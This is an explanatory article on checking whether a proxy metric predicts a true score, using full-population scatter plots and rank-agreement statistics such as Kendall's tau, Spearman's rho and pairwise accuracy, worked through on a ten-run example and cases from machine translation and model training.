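# Checking a proxy metric against a true score with rank agreement and full-population plots

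## The question and the data needed to answer it

In machine learning, a proxy metric is an easily obtained score that developers use to choose among candidates when the score they care about, called the true score, is slow or expensive to obtain. A candidate can be a training run, a checkpoint (a saved state of a model partway through a run), a recipe for filtering and mixing training data, or one of several responses to the same question. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) write in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* that progress in language models often depends on choosing between architectures, corpora and training recipes.

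True scores can be hard to obtain for several reasons. Some evaluations need human experts or an outside experiment, and a large training run may cost too much to repeat for every option. Patel and colleagues add that small models and early checkpoints can all have about the same accuracy on hard reasoning tasks, so measuring accuracy directly doesn't help rank them. The usual substitute is cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers can compute it at any stage of training, but models with similar loss can differ sharply in what they can do.

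A developer who relies on a proxy wants to know whether selecting on it yields candidates with better true scores than selecting without it.

### Two cases

A developer choosing among twenty candidate pretraining corpora cannot afford to train a full-size model on each, so they train a small model on each and use the corpus whose small model does best. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, report that data teams at frontier AI companies do this routinely, then hand the chosen corpus to a separate team that tunes and trains the large model. The proxy is the small model's loss or benchmark score, and the true score is the large model's result after training on the same corpus.

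A small model and a larger one can rank options differently even when they are close in size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how many times to repeat a limited dataset during training. On text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24 in a model with 35 million parameters. At 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss by 0.139 nat (a unit of loss), a much larger gap than the 0.008 nat between 24 repetitions and 16. Rankings can also reverse when model size stays the same. Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of one corpus, and a slight increase in the learning rate changed which version looked better. A proxy's ranking can therefore depend on how its score is computed, as well as on the size of the model.

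The other case is choosing among responses. A language model writes several answers to one question, a second model (the judge) scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. The judge's score is the proxy, and the true score comes from a more trustworthy source, such as human raters, an answer key or a stronger grader. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, sampled between 4 and 40 responses to each medical or scientific question, had a judge pick one, and had a different model grade the pick. On average, the pick beat a single response by 7.8 points when the judge had 4 responses to choose from and by 17.2 points when it had 40. They also graded the average response and the best one available, so the judge's picks can be compared with a random pick and a perfect one. One of their two judges is from the same model family as the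 grader, so the two may share some mistakes, which would inflate that judge's results.

### Why one success is weak evidence

A good true score for the run that ranked highest on a proxy doesn't by itself show that the proxy works, though people often cite it as evidence. It doesn't show how that run compares with the candidates the developer rejected. If most candidates in the pool are good, a run picked at random would probably turn out well too.

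Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) observe in *DataDecide* that researchers had validated small-scale data experiments "without observing the counterfactual outcome", either by training one impressive large model on the chosen data or by closely predicting the scores of a few large models.

A small audit in *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the loss concrete. In that work a language model ranks candidate data recipes so that the search can spend its expensive evaluations on the promising ones. At five decision points the researchers went back and evaluated all five competing recipes. The recipes ranked first had true scores of 39.95, 40.62, 41.07, 38.72 and 42.20, which on their own look like five successes of about the same size. The scores of their rivals complicate that. The recipe ranked first was truly the best in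 only two of the five decisions, and in one it came third, two points behind the best. On the other hand, it beat the average of its group every time, by between 1.1 and 3.5 points. Nobody could have worked out either fact from the five winning scores. (Five decisions are far too few to say how good the ranker is in general.)

A lone winner is even weaker evidence because it may have won by luck. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the programs that decide which of a language model's earlier attempts at a problem to build on next. Researchers tend to compare harnesses on a handful of runs, too few to tell an improvement from a lucky run. So Gupta and colleagues ran a simple baseline 30 or 100 times on each problem, then repeatedly drew five of those runs at random and kept the best. This showed how well the baseline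 can do in five runs, and a new harness had to do better.

Statisticians call this missing comparison the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) illustrates it with a microlending company that had repayment records only for applicants its loan officers had approved. The company could use these records to check whether a new model was right to refuse applicants the officers had approved, but not whether it was right to approve applicants they had refused, because those applicants never received loans. A developer who trains the large model only on the winning corpus has the same gap in their records but can usually fill it by paying for more training.

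### What to record

The data needed is a table with one row for every candidate, holding its proxy score and its true score. The population is all the candidates, including failures such as runs that diverged, recipes that someone abandoned early, and responses that the judge put last. Leaving out the failures can make a proxy look worse than it is, if it reliably scores them low, or better than it is, if it scores some of them highly.

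Many selection procedures prevent the collection of this data. *Faynt* (2026), a project that trains models to play the fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, tuned a 75-million-parameter model by starting sixteen training recipes and continuing only the half with the lowest validation loss after each stage, until one remained. This saves a great deal of computing, but there is no data on how the eliminated recipes would have performed with further training, so nobody can tell whether one dropped at the first cut would have finished ahead. To check such a rule, a developer has to continue training the eliminated recipes, or at least a random sample of them if the budget can't cover all.

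The true score must also come from held-out data, meaning data that was not used to compute the proxy or to make the selection. If both scores came from the same hundred test questions, a run that happened to suit those questions would score well on both, and part of the agreement between the scores would be due to that chance. Using a different test set for the true score removes this problem.

The "true" score can itself be a proxy. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) acknowledges that the study's reference labels are proxies for real quality. In practice, the true score is the best available measure that was not used for selection.

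### Four decisions

Even with a full table, the question "Does selecting on the proxy help?" is incomplete, because selecting can mean several things. Landesberg begins a checklist for people who use judges with "State the decision target," and the advice applies to proxies generally. Four decisions are common.

The simplest use of a proxy metric is to pick the better of two options, such as two corpora or two responses. The proxy only has to put that one pair in the right order. How hard this is depends on the pair, since almost any proxy will score a good run above a broken one.

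A developer who keeps only a top fraction of candidates uses a selection threshold, the proxy value that separates the kept from the dropped. *Faynt* selects by halving. Gupta and colleagues start several harnesses, drop the runs with weak early scores and give the freed computing to the remaining runs, which worked better than committing to one harness at random. At that stage, a proxy's ranking errors matter only if they put a candidate on the wrong side of the threshold, so errors in the order within either group do no harm.

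When the developer wants a single winner, the judge only needs to identify the best response. Landesberg gives an example with four responses of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that ties all four leaves the choice to chance, and the expected quality drops to about 0.74. If the judge ranks the 0.90 response first, its ordering of the other three makes no difference.

A judge that is good at comparing two candidates is not necessarily good at picking the best of many, either. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) presents a benchmark in which judges must recognise a sound piece of work by a research agent among copies with planted errors. The judges did worse when they had to rank the sound version above four to seven flawed ones than above just one. Part of that drop arises because the sound version must beat every rival, but a developer who picks winners from large pools faces the same difficulty.

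The last decision is when to stop within a run. Here the proxy determines both which checkpoint the developer keeps and whether training continues. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated these two roles in *Don't stop me now*. They trained image and tabular classifiers for the full planned length and recorded validation and test scores throughout. Then they compared two procedures on the same runs. One chose the checkpoint with the best validation score after training had finished. The other stopped once the validation score had gone a set number of passes through the data (20, in their tests) without improving, and kept the best checkpoint up to that point. They judged each procedure by how far the test score of its chosen checkpoint fell below the best test score in the full run.

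When checkpoints could be chosen from the whole run, selecting on the validation version of the target metric, such as accuracy, often did as well as or better than selecting on a validation loss. Under early stopping, the ranking of the criteria changed substantially, and the metric-based ones could leave larger shortfalls. A proxy that ranks the checkpoints of a finished run well can therefore be a poor criterion for deciding when to stop training. A likely reason is that accuracy moves in steps and the stopping rule treats a tie as no improvement, so accuracy can stay flat long enough to trigger the stop while the loss is still falling.

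### Ten runs and two proxies

This made-up example for comparing the different summaries is small enough to check by hand. A developer has trained ten runs, A to J, and measured a held-out true score for each. Higher scores are better. The mean true score is 51, which is the average result of picking a run at random. Proxy 1 gives each run a score. For Proxy 2 only the order matters, so the table shows ranks, with 1 as the best.

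| Run | True score | Proxy 1 (score) | Proxy 2 (rank) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 61 | 90 | 4 |
| B | 66 | 88 | 3 |
| C | 68 | 86 | 2 |
| D | 70 | 84 | 1 |
| E | 58 | 70 | 10 |
| F | 52 | 60 | 9 |
| G | 45 | 50 | 8 |
| H | 38 | 40 | 7 |
| I | 30 | 30 | 6 |
| J | 22 | 20 | 5 |

Proxy 1 ranks A first, and Proxy 2 ranks D first. Both A and D have true scores well above 51, so a developer who looked only at the top result could call either proxy a success. Which proxy is better?

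One approach is to plot proxy against true score for all ten runs before computing anything. Another is to measure how well each proxy reproduces the order of the whole population. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), a study of settings for a method that trains language models on preferences, notes that rank correlation measures the full ordering, while choosing a configuration depends mainly on the top of it. This suggests a third approach, which is to measure agreement only among the runs near the selection threshold. The last approach is to measure how much better the selected runs are than runs picked at random.

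## The case for plotting every run first

One view is that no single number describes how a proxy relates to the true score, so a developer should plot all the points before computing anything. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) came to this view in *Tangled up in BLEU* after re-examining how well automatic metrics for machine translation agree with human ratings. They found that very different patterns of error can give the same correlation, and they recommend plotting metric scores against human scores.

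The classic demonstration is a set of four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. Scientific American quotes his complaint that statisticians learn to believe that "numerical calculations are exact, but graphs are rough." The full data appear in NIST's *An EDA/Graphics Example*, a page of the US standards agency's statistics handbook. Each set has eleven points, and all four have the same means, the same fitted line and a Pearson correlation of about 0.816. (Pearson's correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, from 1 for a perfect rise to -1 for a perfect fall.)

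Suppose X is a proxy, Y is the true score, and a developer picks the candidate with the highest X. The average Y is 7.5 in every set.

| Anscombe's set | Shape | Y of the pick | Rank of the pick among 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Straight line with scatter | 9.96 | 2nd |
| 2 | Curve that peaks, then falls | 8.10 | 7th |
| 3 | Straight line plus one outlier | 8.84 | 2nd |
| 4 | Ten candidates with equal X, one far away | 12.50 | 1st |

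The same correlation can occur whether the pick is the best of eleven candidates or barely above average. In the curved set, Y peaks at an X of 11, and the pick is well past that, at 14. In set 4 the pick is excellent, but one distant point produces the whole correlation. If that candidate were unavailable, the proxy wouldn't help you choose among the other ten.

### Building the plot

The plot has the proxy on the horizontal axis and the true score on the vertical axis, with one point for each candidate. A vertical line marks the selection threshold, and a distinct symbol marks the candidate ranked first by the proxy. A horizontal line at the mean true score also helps, because it shows the average true score to expect from a random pick.

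The plot should include failed runs. If a run diverged and has no true score, a cross on the bottom edge at its proxy value shows whether that value was high. If the plot includes several checkpoints from one run, a line should join them in training order so that readers don't mistake them for independent runs.

Both scores are noisy, so each point needs error bars on both axes. Without them, a reader can't tell a real reversal between two neighbouring points from chance. Resampling the test questions takes little compute and gives an estimate of the noise. Repeating the training with other random seeds takes more compute but also captures random variation between training runs.

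When there are several true scores, each should have its own panel. Patel and colleagues do this for six benchmarks, plotting models' accuracy against the score of a learned proxy. They report an average rank correlation of 0.81 for that proxy, compared with 0.36 for cross-entropy loss on web text. The separate panels let a reader check whether one benchmark behaves differently from the rest.

In the plot for Proxy 1 from the running example, the points climb steadily from J at the lower left (proxy 20, true score 22) to E (70 and 58). After a gap, four runs sit close together on the right. D is the highest of them, with a proxy score of 84 and a true score of 70. From there the true score falls as the proxy rises, to 68 for C, 66 for B and 61 for A, the run with the highest proxy score. A is 10 points above the mean line and 9 below D. The Pearson correlation over all ten runs is 0.98, which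 does not show that the proxy ranks the top four in exactly the reverse of their true order.

### Reading the shapes

The meaning of a lone outlier depends on where it lies. A point at the lower left is a bad run with a low proxy score, which is useful if the proxy is meant to catch broken runs but gives the developer no information about the others. A point at the lower right is a bad run with a high proxy score, and a developer selecting on the proxy might well have chosen it.

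Points often fall into separate clusters, for example when the population mixes two architectures. The correlation may then come entirely from the gap between clusters. Colouring the points by architecture shows whether it does. If there is no upward slope within either colour, the proxy can be used to pick the better architecture but not the better run within it.

The cloud of points may also flatten towards the right. Past the bend, a higher proxy score no longer goes with a higher true score, so the proxy can screen out weak candidates but ranks strong ones little better than chance. Sometimes this happens because the test behind the true score is too easy to separate good candidates, and a harder test would restore the slope.

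A downturn at the highest proxy values is worse than flattening, because selecting harder on the proxy then lowers the true score. Proxy 1 has this shape, and so do the independently written programs in *The Little Scientist* (2026), where the program with the highest proxy score did badly on the full benchmark. But four points are weak evidence for a downturn. If the error bars on A and D overlap heavily, the developer should measure those runs again before concluding much.

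### Translation metrics in 2019

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a competition for automatic metrics, which developers use as proxies for human judgement. In 2019 the organisers scored each metric by its Pearson correlation with human ratings of translation systems. People rated translations from 0 to 100, and a system's true score was its average rating, adjusted for each rater's habits. Mathur and colleagues reanalysed these data and found a mistake in how the metrics were evaluated. The translation systems are long out of date, but anyone who correlates a proxy with a true score can make the same mistake.

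The most extreme case is YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with the source sentence instead of a human reference translation. On 22 English–German systems, its correlation with the human scores was 0.92. Two of those systems were much worse than the rest, and YiSi-2 gave the worst one a suitably low score. Without those two, the correlation was -0.01, so the metric would not have helped a developer choose among the other twenty.

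The two bad systems also hid differences between metrics. BLEU, which counts word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference, had a correlation of 0.97 on all 22 systems, close to the 0.99 of the newer YiSi-1. Without those two systems, BLEU's correlation fell to 0.81 and YiSi-1's only to 0.92.

Mathur and colleagues propose a rule for finding outliers so that nobody has to pick them by eye. It begins with the median human score $m$ and the typical distance from it:

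$$\text{MAD} = 1.483 \times \text{median}(|s_i - m|)$$

The human score of system $i$ is $s_i$, and MAD stands for median absolute deviation. The factor 1.483 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the scores follow a bell curve. The rule removes any system for which $|s_i - m| / \text{MAD}$ exceeds 2.5. It uses medians because extreme scores distort the mean and the standard deviation, which can keep an outlier from being detected.

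In the running example, the median true score is 55 and the median distance from it is 12, so the MAD is 17.8. The worst run, J, is 33 points below the median, or 1.85 MADs, so the rule keeps all ten runs. The rule would drop J only if it scored below about 10.

The rule uses only the human scores because a point can also stand out when its metric score conflicts with its human score, and such a point may be the best evidence of what is wrong with the metric. Dropping outliers can mislead even under this rule. On English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to a poor system, and its correlation with the human scores over 12 systems was -0.77. Removing that system raises the correlation to 0.13, which hides a serious error and makes the metric look merely useless. A developer should therefore compute the correlation with and without outliers, and keep the outliers on the plot.

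Mathur and colleagues also tested the claim that metrics fail on good translations. The apparent evidence came from the organisers, who had noticed that in 7 of 18 language pairs the correlation shrank as they narrowed the field to the best systems, and that it was near zero or negative with only four left. Narrowing the field also left fewer systems, and correlations on a few points are unstable. So Mathur and colleagues used a window of fixed size, either four or eight systems, and slid it from the worst systems to the best.

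Correlations across only four systems varied widely. On German–English, BLEU and another metric, chrF, correlated perfectly with the human scores for the systems ranked second to fifth, but the correlation was -1 for the top four. Those two windows share three systems. If those three are close together, the fourth largely determines the slope, which can cause a swing like this. Larger windows gave steadier correlations, with no consistent decline towards the top. Mathur and colleagues concluded that 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to settle whether metrics get less reliable as translations improve. The same caution applies to the four runs at the right of Proxy 1's plot.

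Finally, they plotted differences between systems instead of scores, which is closer to how researchers use a metric and shows errors that a correlation of 0.97 does not. They compared the gap in the metric with the gap in human ratings for 1,362 pairs of systems. When BLEU showed a statistically significant gap of up to 3 points, human ratings did not differ significantly in more than half of the pairs. Even at 3 to 5 points, about a quarter of the pairs were of similar quality. Most papers of the time reported gains of only 1 or 2 points. BLEU also missed real differences, as human raters still preferred one system in half of the pairs where the BLEU gap was not significant.

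### A proxy rebuilt from its misses

*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents competing in a challenge to predict how unfamiliar types of human cell respond when researchers suppress particular genes. The official grader accepted two entries a day. Over 34 days the agents ran 4,550 experiments and got 47 official scores, so they made nearly every choice using a local proxy, which scored predictions on cell types with known responses. They rebuilt this proxy several times, and a plot of local against official scores compares the versions.

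The original proxy had a Pearson correlation of 0.24 with the official score. It tested the model on cell types that resembled its training data, and it gave 0.33 to an entry that the grader scored at 0.10. The replacement proxy tested the model on a stem cell line unlike any in the training data, and the correlation rose to 0.79.

The next revision of the proxy came from a single entry that gained 0.0115 on the official score but lost 0.010 on the proxy. The agents traced the disagreement to measurement noise. Each cell in the stem cell data had about 54,000 counted molecules, against a median of 20,000 in the challenge's cells, so the proxy's test data were much less noisy than the grader's. The agents randomly discarded counts from the stem cell data until the depths matched. The revised proxy put four earlier entries in their official order, and its correlation was 0.88. Dropping the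 entry as an outlier would have removed the evidence that led to this fix.

They also had tied candidates like Anscombe's. One of the score's six components is zero for any prediction whose error exceeds a limit. In one run of the search it was zero in all 108 complete evaluations, so that component didn't show whether a change made the error better or worse. The human researcher pointed this out, and the team made the raw error a separate objective. The largest gain of the campaign followed, though that entry combined several changes.

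The plot has shaded 95% bootstrap bands (ranges that come from resampling the points), but the paper doesn't give their values or the number of points behind the correlations of 0.24, 0.79 and 0.88. Each version can have at most 45 points, since two of the 47 entries were repeats. A later proxy, which simulated the final test phase, had a correlation of 0.76 on twelve entries. Fisher's transformation, a textbook approximation, gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.33 to 0.93. Even this is probably too narrow, because nearly every entry was a modification of an earlier one. The interval contains both 0.79 and 0.88, so the order of the later versions means little. The agents also built the versions behind 0.79 and 0.88 to fix disagreements with the grader on entries they had already submitted, which makes agreement on those entries easier to get. The improvement over the original version is more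 believable, mainly because the original failed so badly.

A high correlation also didn't make the proxy reliable for single decisions. Official scores rose from 0.10 to 0.23 over the month, and a proxy that follows this rise will correlate well with the grader. By the end, though, the agents were choosing between entries a few thousandths apart. One late change gained 0.0192 locally but lost 0.0033 officially, and another gained 0.0027 but lost 0.0031. Even the simulation got the direction right for only 7 of 10 changes, compared with 2 of 6 for the original proxy. On the plot, these late entries form a small cluster at the top of a long slope.

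### Objections

People may see what they expect in a plot. In *Seeing What You Believe or Believing What You See* (2022), Xiong, Stokes and colleagues asked people recruited online to estimate correlations from scatter plots. They saw the same data twice, once with axes labelled X and Y and once with real topics, such as environmental regulation and air quality. Those who believed two quantities were related overestimated the correlation by about 0.1, and those who believed they were unrelated underestimated it by about as much. A developer who designed a proxy probably has a stronger belief about it than these participants had about air quality.

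The experiment used only true correlations of 0.4 and 0.6, and participants estimated a number instead of judging a shape, so the size of the bias may not carry over. But estimates were more accurate with the neutral labels, so an easy remedy could be to remove the axis names and have a colleague who doesn't know which proxy is which read the plots.

When a plot shows thousands of responses, the points cover one another and readers mostly notice the edges of the cloud, where there are few responses. Plotting binned means fixes this. The developer sorts the responses by proxy score, splits them into groups of equal size and plots each group's mean true score with an error bar.

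Large groups can hide a downturn. For Proxy 1, groups of two have means of 26, 41.5, 55, 69 and 63.5 from left to right, so the drop at the end is visible. Groups of five have means of 37.4 and 64.6, which show only a rise. Groups near the selection threshold should be no larger than the number of candidates the developer plans to keep, and it is best to plot the few highest-scoring candidates individually.

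A harder objection is that a plot doesn't settle whether to use the proxy. One person can look at Proxy 1 and see a strong trend, while another sees a proxy that fails at the top. Both are right, and which observation matters depends on what the developer wants to do. The developer can deal with this by writing down a decision rule before looking at the plot. For example, they might decide to use the proxy to keep four runs out of ten if those four average at least 10 points above the mean. They might use it to pick a single winner only if the binned means don't fall at the right-hand end. Proxy 1 passes the test for keeping four runs, which average 66 against a mean of 51, but fails the test for picking one.

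If the developer sees the downturn and instead picks the run with a proxy score nearest 84, they are using a new selection rule fitted to ten points. That rule needs to be tested on fresh runs.

Plots also don't scale to comparing many proxies. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, compared 32 metrics for generated text on 30 data sets, which would take 960 scatter plots. Comparing that many metrics requires ranking them by a number, and the ranking depends on which number is used. Gao and colleagues tried twelve ways of computing a correlation, and on a data set of news summaries no two of them ranked the metrics identically. A developer who computes all twelve and reports the most flattering result has the same problem as one who sees what they hoped for in a plot. The developer therefore has to choose the number for the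 decision rule in advance, and it has to suit the decision.

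## The case for comparing the order of all candidates

Selecting on a proxy uses only the order of its scores. If a developer squared every Proxy 1 score in the running example, the proxy's Pearson correlation with the true score would fall from 0.98 to 0.95, but they would still pick the same runs. On this view, the right test of a proxy is whether it puts all the candidates in the same order as the true score.

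Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, make the argument precise. They study metrics for a model's uncertainty estimates, such as the probability it gives that a patient has a disease. They want to know when such a metric ranks models by how useful they would be in real decisions. Since nobody knows in advance which decision a model will serve, they average over a family of decisions. A metric $M$, for which lower is better, is "decision-aligned" if some strictly increasing function $h$ turns it into the average cost:

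$$h(M(f)) = \int -U_\theta(f)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta$$

Here $f$ stands for a model's predictions, $U_\theta(f)$ for their usefulness in decision $\theta$, and $\pi(\theta)$ for the weight on that decision. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the metric preserves order and ties, meaning that a model with a lower $M$ always has a lower average cost and two models with equal $M$ have equal costs. One direction is immediate, because an increasing function keeps the order. For the other, they construct $h$ by setting $h(m)$ to the cost of any model whose metric value is $m$. All such models have the same cost by the condition on ties, and $h$ is increasing by the condition on order.

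If a proxy metric puts every pair of candidates in the same order as the true score, selecting on the proxy is as good as selecting on the true score. This holds for any subset of the candidates, whether the developer compares two, keeps a top fraction or picks a winner. If the proxy gets even one pair wrong, it selects the worse candidate whenever those two are the only options. Few proxies order every pair correctly, so a developer needs to measure how closely a proxy's order matches the true one.

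### Counting pairs

The simplest measure of rank agreement is pairwise accuracy, which some papers call decision accuracy. It is the share of concordant pairs among all pairs of runs (45 pairs for ten runs). A pair is concordant if the proxy and the true score put its two runs in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders.

Proxy 1 reverses the order of the best four runs, which makes six discordant pairs, and orders the other 39 pairs correctly. Its pairwise accuracy is 39/45, or 86.7%. Proxy 2 orders the best four correctly and puts them above the rest, but it reverses the order of the other six. That makes 15 discordant pairs, so its accuracy is 30/45, or 66.7%.

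Kendall's tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall published in 1938, subtracts the discordant pairs $D$ from the concordant pairs $C$ and divides by the number of pairs $N$:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{N}$$

Kendall's tau is the number of candidate pairs that the proxy orders correctly, minus the number it orders incorrectly, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 when the proxy and the true score give identical orders, -1 when the orders are opposite, and 0 when the proxy orders half the pairs correctly. Proxy 1 orders 39 of the 45 pairs correctly and 6 incorrectly, so its tau is (39 - 6)/45 = 0.733. Proxy 2 orders 30 correctly and 15 incorrectly, so its tau is (30 - 15)/45 = 0.333.

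If there are no ties, every pair that isn't concordant is discordant, so $D = N - C$. Substituting this gives

$$\tau = \frac{2C}{N} - 1, \qquad \text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{C}{N} = \frac{\tau + 1}{2}$$

Tau and pairwise accuracy are therefore the same measurement on two scales. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) gives this derivation and notes that the work usually credited with pairwise accuracy in machine translation did not mention the link to tau, although translation researchers were already using tau.

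A tau of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs are in the right order, but it is easy to misread as 80%. Schneider and colleagues, who use tau to measure how well metrics align with decisions, make this mistake in an appendix. It doesn't affect which metric comes out ahead, but it matters for small values. In one of their case studies, a wind farm sells electricity a day ahead and should hold back when its forecast is too uncertain. They ranked ten forecasting models by each metric and by the money the models would have earned. The best metrics had a median tau of 0.16, which corresponds to 26 of 45 pairs in the right order, or 58%. Misread as 16%, it would seem far worse than a coin toss. For one of those metrics, the middle 90% of results over resampled days ran from -0.16 to 0.38, or 42% to 69% of pairs. Even the best metrics may therefore be little better than a coin toss on this task.

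The main argument for reporting accuracy instead of tau is that people can read it without a conversion. *Signal and Noise* (2025), which studies how reliably benchmarks separate language models, gives this as a reason for using it. An accuracy of 80% means that small and large models rank 80% of the pairs of training corpora in the same order. Accuracy is also the probability of getting a randomly drawn pair right. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tests AI systems that review scientific papers by pairing each weak paper with each strong one and checking whether the weak paper gets more comments. With GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, the weak paper gets more comments in 83% of pairs. A system whose comments were unrelated to quality would get 50%.

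### Spearman's rho

Spearman's rho compares ranks instead of counting pairs. To compute it, a developer ranks the candidates by proxy and by true score, takes the difference $d_i$ between each candidate's two ranks, squares the differences and adds them up. With $n$ candidates and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

This equals the Pearson correlation of the two sets of ranks, which is the general definition and also works with ties.

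Proxy 1 ranks A first, but its true rank is fourth, a difference of 3. B and C are each out by 1, D is out by 3, and the other six runs are in the right place. The squared differences add up to 20, so rho is 1 - 120/990 = 0.879. For Proxy 2, the top four are right, and the other six are out by 5, 3, 1, 1, 3 and 5. The squared differences add up to 70, so rho is 0.576.

| | Pairs right | Pairwise accuracy | Tau | Rho |
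| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy 1 | 39 of 45 | 86.7% | 0.733 | 0.879 |
| Proxy 2 | 30 of 45 | 66.7% | 0.333 | 0.576 |

Rho can also be computed from discordant pairs, because half the sum of squared rank differences equals the sum of the distances between the two candidates in each discordant pair, measured in places in the true ranking. Tau counts every discordant pair equally, while rho gives more weight to pairs that are farther apart in the true ranking. Proxy 1's six discordant pairs are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 places apart, which adds up to 10, half of its sum of squared rank differences of 20.

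Because of this, two proxies can have the same tau but quite different values of rho. Suppose another proxy puts nine of the runs in the correct order but ranks D, the best run, seventh. It also has six discordant pairs, so its tau is 0.733, like Proxy 1's. But D is out of order with runs up to six places away, so rho is only 0.745. A developer who picked only the top-ranked run would get C (true score 68) from this proxy and A (61) from Proxy 1, so the proxy with the lower rho gives the better pick.

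*Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (2026), a study of air-pollution forecasts, argues for tau on the grounds that each discordant pair is "an operational inversion of model order", meaning a case in which someone would choose the wrong model. Rho has no such direct link to a decision. But the study ranks only three models at a time, so the choice between tau and rho hardly matters there. With three models, tau can only be 1, 1/3, -1/3 or -1, rho can only be 1, 1/2, -1/2 or -1, and they always agree on which of two rankings is closer to a third.

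In larger populations it makes sense to report both tau and rho, because a rho that is low relative to tau suggests that some candidate is badly misplaced. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark for legal tasks, uses a version of tau, rho and pairwise accuracy together to check whether two rankings are consistent. Without ties, these are only two separate measurements, because pairwise accuracy adds no evidence beyond the other two.

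### Converting one coefficient into another

Papers report different coefficients, and their values aren't comparable as they stand. Exact conversions exist for one idealised case, in which the proxy and the true score follow a bivariate normal distribution. Each score then has a bell curve, and the scatter plot is an elliptical cloud. If the Pearson correlation is $r$, then in a large population

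$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r, \qquad \rho = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{2}$$

For $r = 0.5$, the arcsine of 0.5 is $\pi/6$, so tau is exactly 1/3 and the proxy orders two thirds of pairs correctly. The arcsine of 0.25 is about 0.2527, so rho is about 0.483.

| Pearson's r | Rho | Tau | Pairs right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 80% |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 86% |
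| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 90% |

Rho stays close to Pearson's correlation, while tau is much lower. A proxy with a rho of 0.9 gets about one pair in seven wrong, even though 0.9 sounds nearly perfect. Wang and colleagues showed that the learning rate can change which corpus looks better. They also found that training the small models with much smaller learning rates raised the ranking correlation with the large models above 0.92 for all three architectures they tested. A value of 0.92 means that about 88% of pairs are in the right order if it is a rho, and 96% if it is a tau. A paper that reports a "rank correlation" should therefore name the coefficient.

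The conversions fail when the cloud of points has another shape. Proxy 1's Pearson correlation of 0.98 would imply that it orders more than 93% of pairs correctly, but it orders only 87% correctly. It reverses the order of the four best runs, which makes 6 of the 45 pairs wrong, but those runs are so close together that the reversal barely changes the Pearson correlation. Anyone who has the data should count the pairs directly.

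### Ties

Judges that give marks out of five and benchmarks with few questions produce many ties. A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, and the variants of tau handle it differently.

Tau-a leaves tied pairs in the denominator, so a proxy with ties can't reach 1 even if it never puts a pair in the wrong order. Tau-b shrinks the denominator to make up for this:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_x)(C + D + T_y)}}$$

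$T_x$ is the number of pairs tied only on the proxy, and $T_y$ is the number tied only on the true score. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian way to evaluate language models, recommends tau-b for data with ties because tau-a may underestimate the correlation.

Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, propose a pairwise accuracy that counts a pair as right if the two scores order it the same way or if both have it tied. If $T_{xy}$ is the number of pairs tied on both, it is

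$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C + T_{xy}}{C + D + T_x + T_y + T_{xy}}$$

These choices can change which proxy looks better. Suppose a coarse version of Proxy 1 gives only three grades: high for A to D, middle for E to G, and low for H to J. Compared with the true scores, which have no ties, it has 33 concordant pairs, no discordant pairs and 12 ties.

| Statistic | What it does with a pair tied on the proxy | Proxy 1 | Coarse proxy |
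| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tau-a | Keeps it in the denominator | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| Tau-b | Partly discounts it | 0.733 | 0.856 |
| Tau as WMT used it in 2013 | Drops it | 0.733 | 1.000 |
| Tau as WMT used it in 2010 | Treats it as discordant | 0.733 | 0.467 |
| Accuracy with half credit | Counts it as half right | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Accuracy of Deutsch and colleagues | Counts it as wrong unless the true scores tie too | 0.867 | 0.733 |

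The coarse proxy can be better than Proxy 1, worse or exactly equal.

The choice of variant depends on what a developer would do with a tie. If they would toss a coin, they would be right half the time, so giving each tie half credit yields the accuracy they can expect. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* counts ties this way. With half credit, accuracy is exactly (tau-a + 1)/2, so the earlier conversion still works. For selection, tau-b makes a coarse proxy look better than it is, because it reduces the penalty for pairs that the proxy fails to separate.

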